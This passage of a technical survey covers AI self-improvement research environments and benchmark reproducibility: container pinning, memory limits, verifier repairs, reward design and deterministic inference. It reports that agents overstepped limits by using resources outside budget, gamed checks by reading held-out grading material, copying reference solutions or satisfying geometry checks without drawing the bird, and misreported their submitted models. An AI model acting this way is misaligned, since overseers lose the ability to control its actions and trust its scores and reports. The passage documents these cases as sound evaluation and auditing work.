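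In the offline run, Opus 5 could again change only the data for Terminal-Bench. It collected about 2,600 rollouts and trained nine checkpoints for $469, but the submitted system scored 0.079, below the initial 0.105. The run with network access had also ended below the initial score, so the lack of network access is unlikely to be the main reason for the drop. The agent found a different reason, which was that its early training data had mixed the model's reasoning into its replies and so taught the model not to reason. Shared services could not prevent this mistake, which is the kind of research decision RSIGym is meant to expose.

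The agents could run evaluations on the benchmark tasks while they worked, and could read public material about them, so none of these scores come from held-out tasks. Meng and colleagues searched every submission's training data for text shared with the benchmarks, checked where each checkpoint came from, and had a language model review the agent's actions and final files. All the submissions passed these audits. Meng and colleagues excluded one Joint run because the agent, Opus 5, had used resources outside its budget. The audits are good evidence that the agents didn't train models on the test tasks, but an agent can still fit a harness closely to tasks it has seen without breaking any rule.

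Xu and colleagues measured how far such gains carry over. They tested three self-improvement methods that don't change the model's weights on six games, giving 18 combinations of method and game. Scores rose in 16 of these on new levels of the same difficulty, in 14 on harder levels, and in 9 on a different game that called for the same main ability. An environment like RSIGym could use this design by giving the agent one part of each benchmark for development and holding back another part for the final score.

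### Testing whether improvement compounds

*RSI-Env* comes closer to testing recursion, because each accepted version of the model and harness carries out the next round of research. In one run, the system's goal was to use knowledge more accurately, with no target benchmark. Its score on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, rose from 82.0% to 85.0% after it rewrote its harness. The updated system then wrote 48 training examples and trained its own model on them, and the score rose to 88.0%.

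The sequence shows that an updated system can take over the research and still make progress, but it is not evidence of recursive gain, because the original system never attempted the second round from the same point. A fixed outside agent, GPT-5.6 Sol, raised the same starting system to 86.6% in little more than an hour. The improvement was also narrow. The final system's score fell from 65.2% to 53.0% on GPQA Diamond and from 12.4% to 5.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. The environment accepts any new version that runs, even if it is no better, so the system that does the next round of research can inherit such losses.

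The size of the steps is uncertain too. *RSI-Env* describes its question-answering scores as averages over three attempts, but every score in its main results corresponds to a whole number of questions, which would be very unlikely for averages of three. If the scores reflect one attempt per question, each of the two steps on SimpleQA is 15 more correct answers out of 500, and chance could plausibly produce either one. The experiments ran on a cluster of 64 GPUs, which also makes the results hard to check.

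Models have not always succeeded at improving themselves or other copies of themselves. In RSIGym, Qwen3.8-27B compared several trained versions of itself on six SkillsBench tasks and chose one that scored 0.75, up from 0.58. On all 37 tasks, that version scored 0.563, slightly below the initial model's 0.567. *RSIBench-Data* (2026) describes a run in which Kimi K2.6 made seven attempts to train another copy of Kimi K2.6 on software bugs. The candidates improved over time, but none reached the untrained copy's 33%.

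The most direct evidence for better improvers comes from *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). A hyperagent is a program with one part that solves tasks and another that rewrites the whole program, including itself. Zhang and colleagues let hyperagents develop on two tasks, reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots, and then had them produce agents for an unfamiliar one, grading solutions to olympiad maths problems. The hyperagents were still effective, and nearly all the benefit came from the part that does the rewriting. This is close to comparing two improvers on a fresh target. But the underlying language models stayed frozen, and Zhang and colleagues say their results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

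### Building tasks from published papers

RSIGym relies on five existing benchmarks. *RSI-Forge* (Wang, Yi and colleagues, 2026) aims to produce many new research tasks by having AI agents turn papers into environments. An author agent writes the task, a simple starting solution and a verifier. A reproducer agent, which cannot see the author agent's implementation or the test data, then builds the paper's method from scratch. This reproduction has to score higher than the starting solution, which proves that improvement is possible. A reviewer agent has to approve every stage.

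Of the 180 environments accepted in the main run, 79% needed at least one repair after these checks. In 66% of the repair records, the problem was a check that could not detect the failure it was meant to detect. Wang and colleagues started 213 environments to get those 180, then built 30 more with a different model in all three roles.

Scores run from 0 for the starting solution to 1 for a target that may be unattainable. In one environment, the task is to estimate the weather from partial observations. The starting solution has an error of 1.786, the paper's method 1.390 and the target 1.156, so the paper's method scores (1.786 − 1.390) / (1.786 − 1.156) = 0.63.

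Four models then worked on 120 of the environments in three successive sessions of up to an hour. Each session after the first began with the code and notes from the previous one but no memory of the conversation. Claude Opus 5's median score rose from 0.754 to 0.791 to 0.800, and Claude Haiku 4.5's rose from 0.129 to 0.277 to 0.332. In 68 environments, at least one model beat the reproduced method.

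This is repeated work on one solution by an unchanged model, so it is further from recursion than *RSI-Env*. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the value of the inherited notes from that of the extra time. A single three-hour session would be a useful control. The later gains may also be small because of the tasks themselves. Human experts rated the environments only 3.09 out of 5 for how well they resist being exhausted by a single idea, while AI judges rated them 3.98.

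Some environments also left grading material within the agents' reach. The transcripts show that agents accessed held-out material or another run's graded record in 22 of the 480 sequences of sessions. Excluding those sequences changed no model's median by more than 0.006.

*RSI-Atlas* (2026) also builds tasks from papers, but looks for chains in which each paper improves on an earlier one. Each chain yields a series of tasks with known answers, which could be better for studying successive improvement than tasks from unrelated papers. So far the project has tested 20 tasks from six chains.

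### Ten agents on one cluster

RSI Arena gave ten agents six days to turn the same base model, with about 30 billion parameters, into a useful assistant. It told them that the result would be judged by people and scored on unseen tests, but named no benchmark. Such an open-ended goal is unusual. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 45 self-improving systems and found that 69% worked towards a target that a machine could check.

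Every agent produced a working assistant. Huang and colleagues compared each assistant with the version that Nvidia, the base model's developer, had trained to follow instructions. The best, trained by GPT-6 Astra, closed a median of 76% of the gap between the base model and Nvidia's version on 12 benchmarks. Computing time did not predict success. Gemini 3.8 Flash stopped after 19 GPU-hours, yet people preferred its assistant to two others whose agents had each used about 1,000 GPU-hours.

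The agents shared 64 GPUs, and each could use up to 16 at a time. Sharing made the study affordable but made each agent's conditions depend on what the other nine were doing. At one point, four small jobs reserved so much memory on one machine that its other four GPUs sat idle and another agent's job had to wait. Huang and colleagues then introduced a memory limit mid-experiment. One minute later, Grok 4.7 began requesting two GPUs for jobs that had needed one. Two agents also joined about two days late. Because each agent ran only once, nobody can separate the effects of these circumstances from differences in the agents' ability.

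In a second stage, each agent received the votes on its own model and three more days. Eight of the ten models moved closer to Nvidia's in human ratings adjusted for length and formatting. The extra time may explain part of this, but how much is unknown because no agent continued without the votes. A control group without the votes would have been easy to add and would have answered the study's main question about human feedback.

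The instructions never mentioned safety, so the safety tests worked like the hidden measure in an alignment environment. After the first stage, three models gave more harmful help than the untrained base model. In the second stage, the model trained by MiniMax M3.1 Flash improved in the human ratings, but its score for harmful help rose from 2.6 to 24.5 out of 100. An environment that rewards an agent for producing a better model should include such tests even if the study isn't about safety.

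### What another group could repeat

| Environment | What others can get | Cost of the original work | What is hard to repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSIGym | Code, experiment details and results | About $7,500 in services for the 30 Joint runs, plus the agents' own model calls and the final evaluations | Hosted models and services may change |
| RSI-Forge | The environments, on request | A median of 170 million tokens to build each environment, most of them cheap cached input; 1,440 solving sessions | The choice of papers, because the selection procedure is not public |
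| RSI Arena | The checkpoints that agents submitted during the study | About 13,000 GPU-hours, or $47,000 in total at cloud prices | Queues, rule changes and the people who voted |

The easiest check is to score the finished systems again. Anyone can do this for RSI Arena's benchmark results, because the models can be downloaded. Huang and colleagues also ran Nvidia's model on six benchmarks and came within 2.7 points of the published score on each, so another group can test its own set-up against the same scores before rescoring the systems. In RSIGym, an agent submits only an identifier for a checkpoint, so a laboratory that wants others to rescore its systems should also publish the weights and harness.

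Rescoring confirms what one run produced, but showing that one agent is a better researcher than another requires new runs. RSIGym is the most practical of these environments for this because each run is separate and has a price limit. Two agents could each attempt one benchmark five times for at most $5,000 in services. Repeating the first stage of RSI Arena five times would take about 35,000 GPU-hours, and the ten agents would still interfere with one another unless each had its own machines.

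A group that repeats any part of the experiment should work from the platform's records rather than the agents' reports. All ten agents in RSI Arena described their final model in each stage, and some of the descriptions contained errors. GLM-5.3 named the wrong type of GPU in both of its descriptions. After the first stage, Grok 4.7's public page held an earlier model than the one Grok had submitted, so a group that downloaded the model from there would have rescored the wrong system.

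## Packaging, testing and versioning the environment

A second group can repeat an experiment only if it gets the same task, but a task can change without anyone editing it. Software packages get new releases, websites change their defences against automated visitors, and a container that runs well on one provider's machines may run out of memory on another's. A builder therefore has to freeze as much as possible before release, test the rest, and give every later change a version number.

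### Giving a second group the same task

Most agent tasks come in a container, which starts from an image, a saved set of files and programs. The example in Harbor's *Task Structure* refers to its image by a tag, `some-org/some-name:some-tag`, which is a label that the publisher can move to a different image at any time. If the builder uses only a tag, two groups with identical task files may start from different software without warning. A digest prevents this because it is a long number computed from the image's contents and changes whenever they do. The builder should also pin the base image, the starting layer of the task's own image, by digest. Otherwise, a group that rebuilds the container may get a newer operating system. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* (2026), written by one of the benchmark's reviewers, lists pins for both kinds of image among that version's changes.

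Task sets need the same care. The Inspect Harbor package lets another evaluation program run Harbor's task sets. According to Meridian Labs' *Datasets*, it loads the latest revision unless the user gives a digest.

An image fixes only the software it contained when it was built. Anything a script downloads during an attempt can still change. For instance, Harbor's sample test script downloads the testing tool pytest without specifying a version, so a new pytest release could change the verifier. A lock file prevents this by listing the exact version of every package, including those that other packages need. Terminal-Bench goes further and checks that the verifier cannot download anything during an attempt.

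Websites and package servers are harder to control than container images. Terminal-Bench 2.0 fixed its container images but left internet access on. Six months later, Terminal-Bench (2026) reported nine tasks whose external dependencies had changed since release. An earlier version of the benchmark had a task to download a YouTube video, and Terminal-Bench found that a solution might work one day and fail the next because YouTube kept changing its protections against bots. Builders can prevent this by saving copies of the pages and packages a task needs, serving them from inside the environment and blocking the rest of the network. That also takes away tools that agents have in real work, which is why Terminal-Bench kept internet access in version 3.0. A builder who does the same should expect some tasks to break and check the tasks regularly.

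Hardware can change a result even when every file is identical. One Terminal-Bench task involves compiling a large program, and the compiler runs more jobs in parallel when more processor cores are visible, so it ran out of memory on machines with many cores. The Chinese AI company Z.ai fixed this by limiting the number of visible cores. It made similar repairs across the benchmark, such as installing a program that Claude Code crashed without. According to *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), Z.ai reported that these repairs alone raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%. The record for each run should therefore include the sandbox provider, the processor and GPU types, the visible cores, the memory and disk limits, and how many containers shared a machine.

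The last step is to store a configuration file with every result, so that a group that gets a different score can look for the cause. Harbor saves one for each job and another for each attempt. It can also print the full configuration with defaults filled in. This is the version to keep, because a file that lists only the user's choices will produce different settings if a default changes. The file should also record which program ran the task. According to Meridian Labs' *Task Format*, Inspect Harbor ignores the agent's time limit in a Harbor task file, so the same file can give agents more time in Inspect Harbor than in Harbor.

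### How memory limits change a score

Anthropic encountered this problem when its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 did not match the official leaderboard. Up to 6% of tasks failed because of errors in its computing cluster, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, published in February 2026, describes the cause and an experiment that measured its effect.

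Container software reserves a *guaranteed allocation* of memory for each container at the start and shuts the container down if its memory use reaches the *kill limit*. Anthropic's cluster had set both to the figure in the task's specification. If that figure is 2 GB and an agent's programs normally use 1.7 GB but briefly need 2.1 GB, the attempt ends. Raising only the kill limit to 6 GB would let it continue. The provider behind the official leaderboard tolerated such spikes.

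Anthropic ran the benchmark under six resource settings, from strict enforcement of the specification to no limit, with the same Claude model, harness and tasks. The table shows the three settings with the most detailed results.

| Resource limit | Infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with the strict limit |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to the specification | 5.8% | (baseline) |
| Three times the specification | 2.1% | About 2 points higher, within the noise |
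| None | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

Raising resources to three times the specification mainly prevented crashes. The score barely changed, because most attempts that crashed under the strict limit were not heading toward a correct solution. Beyond that point, extra resources helped agents solve tasks. Between the second and third rows, infrastructure errors fell by 1.6 points while the success rate rose by almost 4. Even if every attempt saved from a crash had succeeded, those successes would explain less than half of the gain.

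On one statistical task, some models begin by installing many Python packages, and under a tight memory limit the container runs out of memory before the agent has written any code. Other models write the mathematics from scratch and need very little memory. The memory limit therefore affects which approach works better.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. Anthropic varied the memory for 227 problems, with ten attempts at each, and five times the baseline memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Other Claude models showed the same pattern on Terminal-Bench to varying degrees, but Anthropic had not rigorously tested other companies' models. Anthropic recommends scepticism about leaderboard leads of less than 3 points unless the configurations are known to match.

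Anthropic advises benchmark builders to specify both memory settings for every task and to choose the band between them so that scores at the bottom and top agree within noise. A builder can do this as follows:

1. Run the reference solution and the verifier, and note the most memory they use. Buchanan and colleagues set budgets to at least 1.5 times this requirement in their repairs.
2. Run the task set with the kill limit equal to the guaranteed allocation, then with limits two, three and more times as high. Keep the model and harness the same.
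3. Choose a limit that removes most of the infrastructure errors without changing the score.
4. Publish both settings.

If a group runs each task only once, the results will be so noisy that almost any band will pass a "within noise" test. The rise of about 2 points that Anthropic measured at three times the specification could be a real effect that the experiment was too small to confirm. It is safer to decide in advance how large a difference is acceptable, then run enough attempts to detect it. The builder should also test with as many containers per machine as users will run, since a container can use memory above its guaranteed amount only when other containers are not using it.

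Time limits can have an even larger effect. In Terminal-Bench 2.1, more than half of the failed attempts ended at the time limit. With GPT-5.4, OpenAI's Codex harness scored about 20 points higher than Terminus-2, the benchmark's own simple harness. When Buchanan and colleagues allowed up to 32 times as much time, the gap almost disappeared, so Codex's advantage came mostly from speed.

Two ways of setting the time limit are defensible. Terminal-Bench 4.0 gave every task eight hours, a limit the strongest models rarely reach. Terminal-Bench's *Harbor-Index*, a set of 82 hard tasks from 29 benchmarks, allows roughly 1.2 to 1.5 times the fastest model's running time, because users want a quick solution. Under that rule, GPT-5.5 ran out of time on about 11% of tasks and the open-weight models on 31% to 46%. Scores under the eight-hour limit mostly reflect whether an agent can finish a task,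 while Harbor-Index scores also depend on how fast the provider's servers respond.

### Tests to run before release

The first two tests, which Prime Intellect runs on its software tasks, check that the reference solution passes and that an empty attempt fails. Terminal-Bench runs both automatically whenever someone changes a task. If the reference solution fails, the task may be impossible or its environment may be broken. Rerunning the reference solution every month or so is also an inexpensive way to detect drift. Buchanan and colleagues relied on it for this because the cheaper AI models they tried as auditors seldom agreed on which tasks had drifted.

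A builder should also test the verifier with a plausible wrong answer. In one Terminal-Bench 2.0 task, a faulty build left the verifier without the correct text to compare against, so it accepted answers it should have rejected. The pass rate fell from 53.3% to 36.7% after the repair. An empty submission might not have exposed this fault, since a verifier can reject a missing file and still accept a wrong one.

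One clean run is not enough for any of these tests. Snorkel AI's reviewer ran the reference solutions and verifiers many times, in parallel and back to back, and found failures that a single run did not reveal. If a language model does the scoring, the builder should score one saved output repeatedly. In OpenEnv's *Pelican SVG Environment*, where models draw an animal on a vehicle, eight scorings of the same drawing gave identical results. But one vision model gave a drawing 0.639 for content and another gave it 0.875, a difference worth about 0.15 of the total reward. Anyone who publishes a score should therefore name the judge.

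These tests cannot reveal a verifier with hidden requirements, so someone also has to read what agents did, starting with the tasks that no agent solves. The Harbor-Index team examined the hardest candidate tasks from more than 30 benchmarks and found that about a third were broken. In one, a helper program never triggered the events that the agent was supposed to respond to, so every attempt timed out. In another, the verifier required page elements to have particular names that the instructions did not give.

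High-scoring runs need checking too. One container held a clean copy of the reference solution, and stronger models passed by copying it. Before releasing each task, Terminal-Bench looks for such unplanned shortcuts by telling an agent to cheat on it.

### A reward that rose without a bird

The Pelican environment illustrates why someone should look at the outputs. Its default task, which the programmer Simon Willison made popular, is to draw a pelican riding a bicycle in SVG, a text format for graphics. The model writing the SVG never sees the picture. Seven geometric checks account for 35% of the reward. They test for two level wheels of similar size, something joining them and a rider of suitable proportions. The other 65% comes from a vision model, which first describes the picture without being given the task and then answers yes-or-no questions about features such as the beak.

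OpenEnv's developers trained small models in four runs of 80 steps, switching the judge off in three runs so that only geometry counted. The training reward rose in all four. The developers then scored 24 new drawings from each trained model with the judge on. The table shows the results for a model with 1.7 billion parameters.

| Version of the model | Geometry score | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
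| Untrained (average of five measurements) | 0.374 | 0.005 |
| Trained without the judge (two runs) | 0.619 and 0.643 | 0.008 and 0.014 |
| Trained with the judge (one run) | 0.321 | 0.002 |

Without the judge, the model learned to write valid SVG and to arrange shapes like a bicycle, but it did not learn to draw a bird, because the geometry checks do not test for one. Two equal circles with a bar between them and any blob above earn full marks for geometry, and the model learned to draw exactly this figure. In one run, the judge's unprompted descriptions mentioned a bird once before training and never afterwards.

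Adding the judge did not help, because an untrained model this small almost never gets a score above zero from it. Only 2 of 24 untrained drawings did so for content. If the judge gives every drawing in a group zero, its part of the reward gives GRPO nothing to compare. OpenEnv also attributes the result to the smaller weight on geometry, but this explanation is less certain because it rests on one run. Also, if the trainer divides by the group's standard deviation, multiplying every reward by 0.35 doesn't change the advantages. Either way, it is sound practice to measure how often the judge gives the untrained model a score above zero before paying for a training run with it.

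Looking at the low-scoring drawings was just as useful, because it exposed a fault in the scorer that the average scores had not revealed. SVG lets a drawing define a shape, such as a wheel, once and then place copies of it. The scorer counted the original and ignored the copies, so some correct drawings lost marks. Fixing the fault raised one drawing's geometry score from 0.333 to 1.000.

### When the machinery fails

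Hugging Face's *Training a coding model to paint watercolours with TRL and OpenEnv* (2026) describes a similar project, in which a model writes a short program that paints a flower. A browser renders the painting and two other models score it. Whenever the rendering timed out or a scorer did not respond, the environment returned a reward of 0, the same as for a very bad painting. This happened to about 1.5% of rollouts overall and to 5.2% in the worst run.

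GRPO calculates advantages from a group's average and standard deviation, so a false zero distorts them. In an invented example, three paintings receive 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80, and the fourth receives zero because its rendering times out.

| Painting | Reward | Advantage if the timeout counts as 0 | Advantage if the timeout is left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | +0.24 | −1.22 |
| B | 0.70 | +0.56 | 0 |
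| C | 0.80 | +0.88 | +1.22 |
| D | Unknown | −1.69 | None |

With the false zero, the average falls from 0.70 to 0.525 and the standard deviation rises from 0.08 to 0.31. Painting A, the worst of the three the scorers saw, now has a positive advantage, so training makes the choices behind it more likely. The difference between A and C shrinks to about a quarter of its proper size. Painting D gets the strongest push, and it is downwards, although D may have been the best. If the trainer doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the difference between A and C keeps its proper size, but A's advantage still has the wrong sign (+0.075 instead of −0.10).

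Hugging Face changed the environment to return a missing value in these cases and excluded the affected rollouts from the group. This is worthwhile even when the failure rate is low. If failures are random, a 5.2% failure rate would otherwise put a false zero in about one in three groups of eight rollouts.

The failures may not have been random, though. Renderings took 69 to 96 seconds and the deadline was 90 seconds, so paintings with more elaborate effects were probably more likely to miss it. Scoring the timed-out paintings as zero would teach the model to paint simply. Leaving them out avoids this, but the model still gets no credit for elaborate paintings that miss the deadline. A longer deadline would solve both problems.

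Leaving failures out also creates a loophole if the agent can cause them, because an agent that expects a poor score would do better to crash the scorer and get no score. The environment should therefore separate failures of the machinery from failures the agent caused, and score the latter as zero. Pelican has a related safeguard that keeps the judge's part of the reward at zero if the judge fails, and flags the result so that the researcher can drop or repeat the attempt. If Pelican gave geometry the full weight instead, a perfect bicycle with no bird would score 1.0 when the judge was broken and 0.35 when it was working.

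The same decision affects test scores. Suppose an agent passes 50 of 100 attempts, fails 44 and loses 6 to infrastructure errors. Its score is 50% if the errors count as failures and 53% if they don't. The best solution is to rerun the lost attempts, with the same number of retries for every agent. If that costs too much, the group should publish the number of errors and both scores. Buchanan and colleagues had to set aside roughly 27% of attempts as infrastructure errors when they analyzed why attempts failed, and the remaining attempts may not be a fair sample.

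### Defects in 28 of 89 tasks

Before its release in November 2025, Terminal-Bench 2.0 went through human review, AI review and deliberate attempts to exploit it. Within months, users had filed more than 50 reports of defective tasks. Buchanan and colleagues audited the benchmark with one AI agent that gathered evidence, another that proposed a diagnosis and a repair, and a third that checked both and reran the reference solution. People made the final decisions. The team repaired 28 of the 89 tasks and released the result as version 2.1.

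In 16 tasks, the instructions and the verifier disagreed. Twelve tasks had drifted, and eight had an unsuitable environment, usually with too little memory or time. Some had more than one defect. The release announcement counted nine cases of drift, so the categories leave some room for judgement.

Buchanan and colleagues then ran 19 combinations of model and harness on both versions. Scores rose by as much as 12 points. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 gained the most and moved up three places. Five tasks accounted for 63% of the total change in pass rates on the repaired tasks. The pass rate on each rose from 15% or less to more than 50%, mostly because the old verifier had rejected valid solutions. Together, these five tasks added about 3.4 points to the average score. The pass rate fell on ten of the repaired tasks, in some cases because the old verifier had been too lenient.

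The order of the agents hardly changed between the two versions, with a rank correlation of 0.958, where 1 would mean an identical order. This supports broad comparisons, such as between a leading model and a small one. It is much weaker evidence about agents with similar scores, because the wide range of ability across all the agents keeps the correlation high even when these agents swap places, so one agent's 3-point lead over another could easily depend on the version.

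People still need to check automated audits. The workflow flagged 35 tasks, of which the maintainers repaired 20, and missed eight others that they repaired, giving it a precision of 57.1% and a recall of 71.4%. These figures may overstate its accuracy, because the workflow had helped to choose the repairs. Of 34 tasks from a draft of Harbor-Index, it flagged 14, and reviewers confirmed 12 of those. They also found defects it had missed, including a wrong reference answer.

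Auditors also have to choose what to repair when the instructions and the verifier don't match. They can add the missing requirement to the instructions or make the verifier accept any correct solution. Z.ai changed the instructions in its own repaired version. Terminal-Bench 2.1 more often changed the verifier, because telling the agent what the verifier checks can give away part of the solution. Two careful groups can therefore repair the same defect and end up with tasks of different difficulty.

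### Version numbers that show what to rerun

*Every benchmark is broken*, an independent audit published before version 2.1, had asked for a release that would only correct known errors, so that models needed rerunning only on the changed tasks. Terminal-Bench now has a rule for this. A version number has three parts, such as 4.0.0, and the part that changes tells users what to do with old results:

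- **First number: rerun.** The agent's situation has changed, for example through new tasks, different instructions or more memory.
- **Second number: regrade.** Only the verifier has changed, so it can score the saved outputs again without any new model calls.
- **Third number: reuse.** The change does not affect scores, as with a correction to the documentation.

Suppose the calendar assistant from earlier is at version 2.3.1, with 100 requests and five attempts at each. The builder makes three changes, each to a different request.

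| Change | New version if made alone | What happens to the old attempts |
|---|---|---|
| A request now names the calendar instead of describing it | 3.0.0 | Rerun five attempts |
| The verifier now accepts access given through a group as well as access given directly | 2.4.0 | Regrade five saved databases |
| The builder corrects an author's name in the documentation | 2.3.2 | Reuse all attempts |

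Released together, these changes make version 3.0.0, because the largest change to any task determines the task set's version number. But each task also has its own version number, so each model needs only five new attempts and five regradings, and the other 490 attempts remain valid. Changing the memory limit of every request would require rerunning all 500. Terminal-Bench went from 3.0 to 4.0 rather than 3.1 because the new release changed time and memory limits throughout. It also repaired 19 tasks and removed eight, two of them because their solutions had become public.

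Regrading requires the environment to have saved everything the verifier needs. It is invalid if the agent saw its score during the episode, since a different score might have led it to act differently. The verifier should run in its own container, as it has in Terminal-Bench since version 3.0. The separate container also makes it harder for an agent to tamper with the tests. Harbor records which attempt each regraded result came from and the digest of the original task.

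Training results are an exception. If a model was trained on the old verifier's rewards, rescoring its outputs with the new verifier shows how good that training was by the new standard, but not what the model would have learned from the corrected reward. For a group that uses the environment for training, a change of verifier is therefore a reason to retrain.

Terminal-Bench lists pinning a moving dependency among the changes that allow reuse of old attempts. This is right only if the pinned version behaves like the one that was current when those attempts were run.

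### Frozen or continuously repaired

A frozen benchmark never changes, so a score from last year and one from today refer to the same tasks. It needs no maintenance, and no one can suspect the maintainers of changing it to favour a particular model. Continuous repair is expensive by comparison, because models have to be rerun. A full run of Terminal-Bench 4.0 used 6.5 billion tokens with Claude Opus 5 and 21.6 billion with Sonnet 5. Models that their providers have withdrawn can't be rerun, so they have no comparable scores after the next change to the version's first number. Removing tasks that every model solves also lowers scores. A model that solved 37 of 74 tasks would drop from 50% to 48.6% if the maintainers removed two of the tasks it had solved, even though it had become no worse.

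Terminal-Bench's *Continuous Benchmarks* argues in detail for repairing benchmarks after release, because testing before release can't find every defect. New agents find valid solutions that the verifier rejects and shortcuts that it accepts. Freezing the files preserves those faults, and a task that uses the internet will change even if its files don't. The audit supports this, since nearly a third of a carefully reviewed benchmark was defective within half a year.

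Repairs could favour the agents whose attempts the maintainers study most closely, because the maintainers are most likely to notice those agents' valid solutions. The audit offers no clear evidence of this. Buchanan and colleagues tested their workflow with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 as auditors. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 gained much more than the general trend would predict, but Codex with GPT-5.4 gained less.

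Version numbers remove most of the conflict. Maintainers can keep every published version available and unchanged, and put repairs into the next one. A single study should use one version throughout, even if someone reports a defect halfway through, because changing the tasks between the baseline and the treatment would invalidate the comparison. A leaderboard that people use to choose between current models should move to the repaired version. Running several agents on both versions, as Buchanan and colleagues did, shows how much the repairs alone change the scores.

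A group checking an older result should first run the original version of the environment to see whether the result reproduces, and then run the repaired version. If the result appears only in the original version, it may have depended on that version's defects.

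## Making a training run repeat exactly

Two groups can start from the same version of an environment and still end up with different models. Each step of a reinforcement learning run builds on the one before, so a small difference early on affects everything that follows. A run repeats exactly only if every operation in it gives the same result each time.

### Where two runs diverge

The table lists the sources of variation in roughly the order in which a run meets them.

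| Source | Does a seed control it? | What else an exact repeat needs |
|---|---|---|
| Task sampling | Yes, if the data arrive in the same order | The same files, data loader and number of workers |
| Environment resets | Partly | A fixed hash seed, time zone and file order |
| Token sampling | Only if each request has its own seed | Identical probabilities |
| Tool timing | No | A simulated clock and saved copies of outside data |
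| Order in which parallel episodes finish | No | Waiting for every episode, or a record of the order |
| Numerical differences in generation | No | Sums that the GPU always adds in the same order |
| Training update | Partly | A deterministic update on the same number of GPUs |

Fixing the random seeds may not be enough to control task sampling. *UniMaia* (2026), which presents a chess model, reports that with the seeds for Python, NumPy and PyTorch all fixed, repeated runs on one system were nearly identical, but runs on a local computer differed from runs on university servers. The two systems probably loaded the data differently, which changed the order of the examples.

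Resets can vary for reasons that have nothing to do with the task. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026), a training method for coding agents, excluded 166 of 2,438 software tasks because they did not behave consistently. Most of the excluded tasks had tests that depended on the local time zone or on the order in which Python lists the members of a set. When the members are text, that order depends on a random value Python picks when a program starts. Researchers have to fix this value before launching the program, because setting a seed inside the program is too late.

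At a temperature above zero, the engine that runs the model draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities. With standard samplers, the draw for one request can depend on the other requests that the engine is processing. *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* describes a sampler without this problem, written by LMSYS, the organisation behind the SGLang engine. The sampler uses the request's own seed to calculate a random number for each candidate token, adds that number to the token's score and picks the token with the highest total.

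Commercial providers may accept a seed without guaranteeing the same reply to the same request. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) sent a model the same request 50 times with the same seed, asking it to write a program that simulates a small environment. The first three replies contained three different programs, and 18 of the 50 programs were exactly right. A group that sent the request only once could have reported either success or failure.

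Setting a random seed does not control how quickly a website responds. *ContractBench* (2026), a test of how agents handle tool results, replaces the real clock with a simulated one. It also stores a hash of each episode's record, a short fingerprint used to check quickly whether two episodes are identical. With this setup, most of its 33 tasks gave the same results every time, but eight still accounted for most of the variation between runs. Memory limits can cause similar variation, as can the order in which multiple agents act.

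The order in which episodes finish matters most for long tasks. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a run in which the median episode took about 12 minutes and roughly 2% took longer than an hour. About one training step in five used at least one episode that had run for more than six hours. The system updates the weights while episodes are still in progress and discards episodes that miss their deadline. A slow network connection can therefore determine which episodes the model learns from. A single episode can also contain tokens from several versions of the model. On average, the tokens came from weights five versions older than the trainer's.

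*DORA* (2026) reports that other systems start more episodes than they need and drop the slowest. This makes the result depend on timing and favours short episodes. Waiting for every episode and then sorting them by task number avoids both problems, but leaves the GPUs idle until the slowest episode ends.

The last source of variation between runs is the training update. The trainer calculates it by adding up contributions from every token, and some GPU programs add each processor core's contribution as soon as it is ready. The order of addition then changes from run to run, which can change the result.

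### Why identical requests get different answers

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. In Python, where 1e20 means 1 followed by 20 zeros, (0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 gives 0, while 0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) gives 0.1. Near 1e20, the numbers the computer can store are 16,384 apart, so adding 0.1 to 1e20 changes nothing.

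Much smaller differences in scale have the same effect when the computer keeps fewer digits, as it does in most language models. Suppose it keeps three significant digits and adds 1000, 4, 4 and 4. If one core adds them all in order, each 4 disappears in the rounding and the total is 1000. If a second core adds the last two numbers first, it gets 8, and 1000 + 8 rounds to 1010.

A common explanation for varying replies was that GPU cores finish in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company published in September 2025, shows that this is not the cause when a model generates text. Multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gives the same bits every time. The variation comes from the batch, the group of requests that the server processes together:

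1. The number of requests from other users determines the size of the batch.
2. The size of the batch determines how the GPU divides up each sum. With a large batch, every core can take whole sums. With a small one, several cores may share a sum so that none of them is idle.
3. Dividing a sum differently changes the order of addition, and with it the last digits of the result.
4. If two candidate tokens have almost the same score, those digits can decide which one the model picks. The rest of the reply then follows from that choice.

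To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model gave 80 distinct replies, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

The company's remedy is *batch invariance*: the bits of a reply do not depend on which other requests are in the batch. It wrote new kernels, the small programs that run on a GPU, which add each request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. In attention, the step where the model uses earlier tokens, these kernels fix the size of each part of a sum instead of the number of parts, so a sum over 1,000 tokens always has three parts of 256 and one of 232. With the new kernels, all 1,000 replies were identical.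 In a separate speed test on a smaller model, the time for 1,000 short replies rose from 26 to 42 seconds.

A model's text can change between runs with little change in its score. *DETENT* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-30B-A3B on the 1,319 school maths problems of the GSM8K test set under three levels of server load. With SGLang's standard settings, the text changed on 790 problems and the final answer on 33, but accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%. A group that only needs to reproduce such a score statistically does not need identical text.

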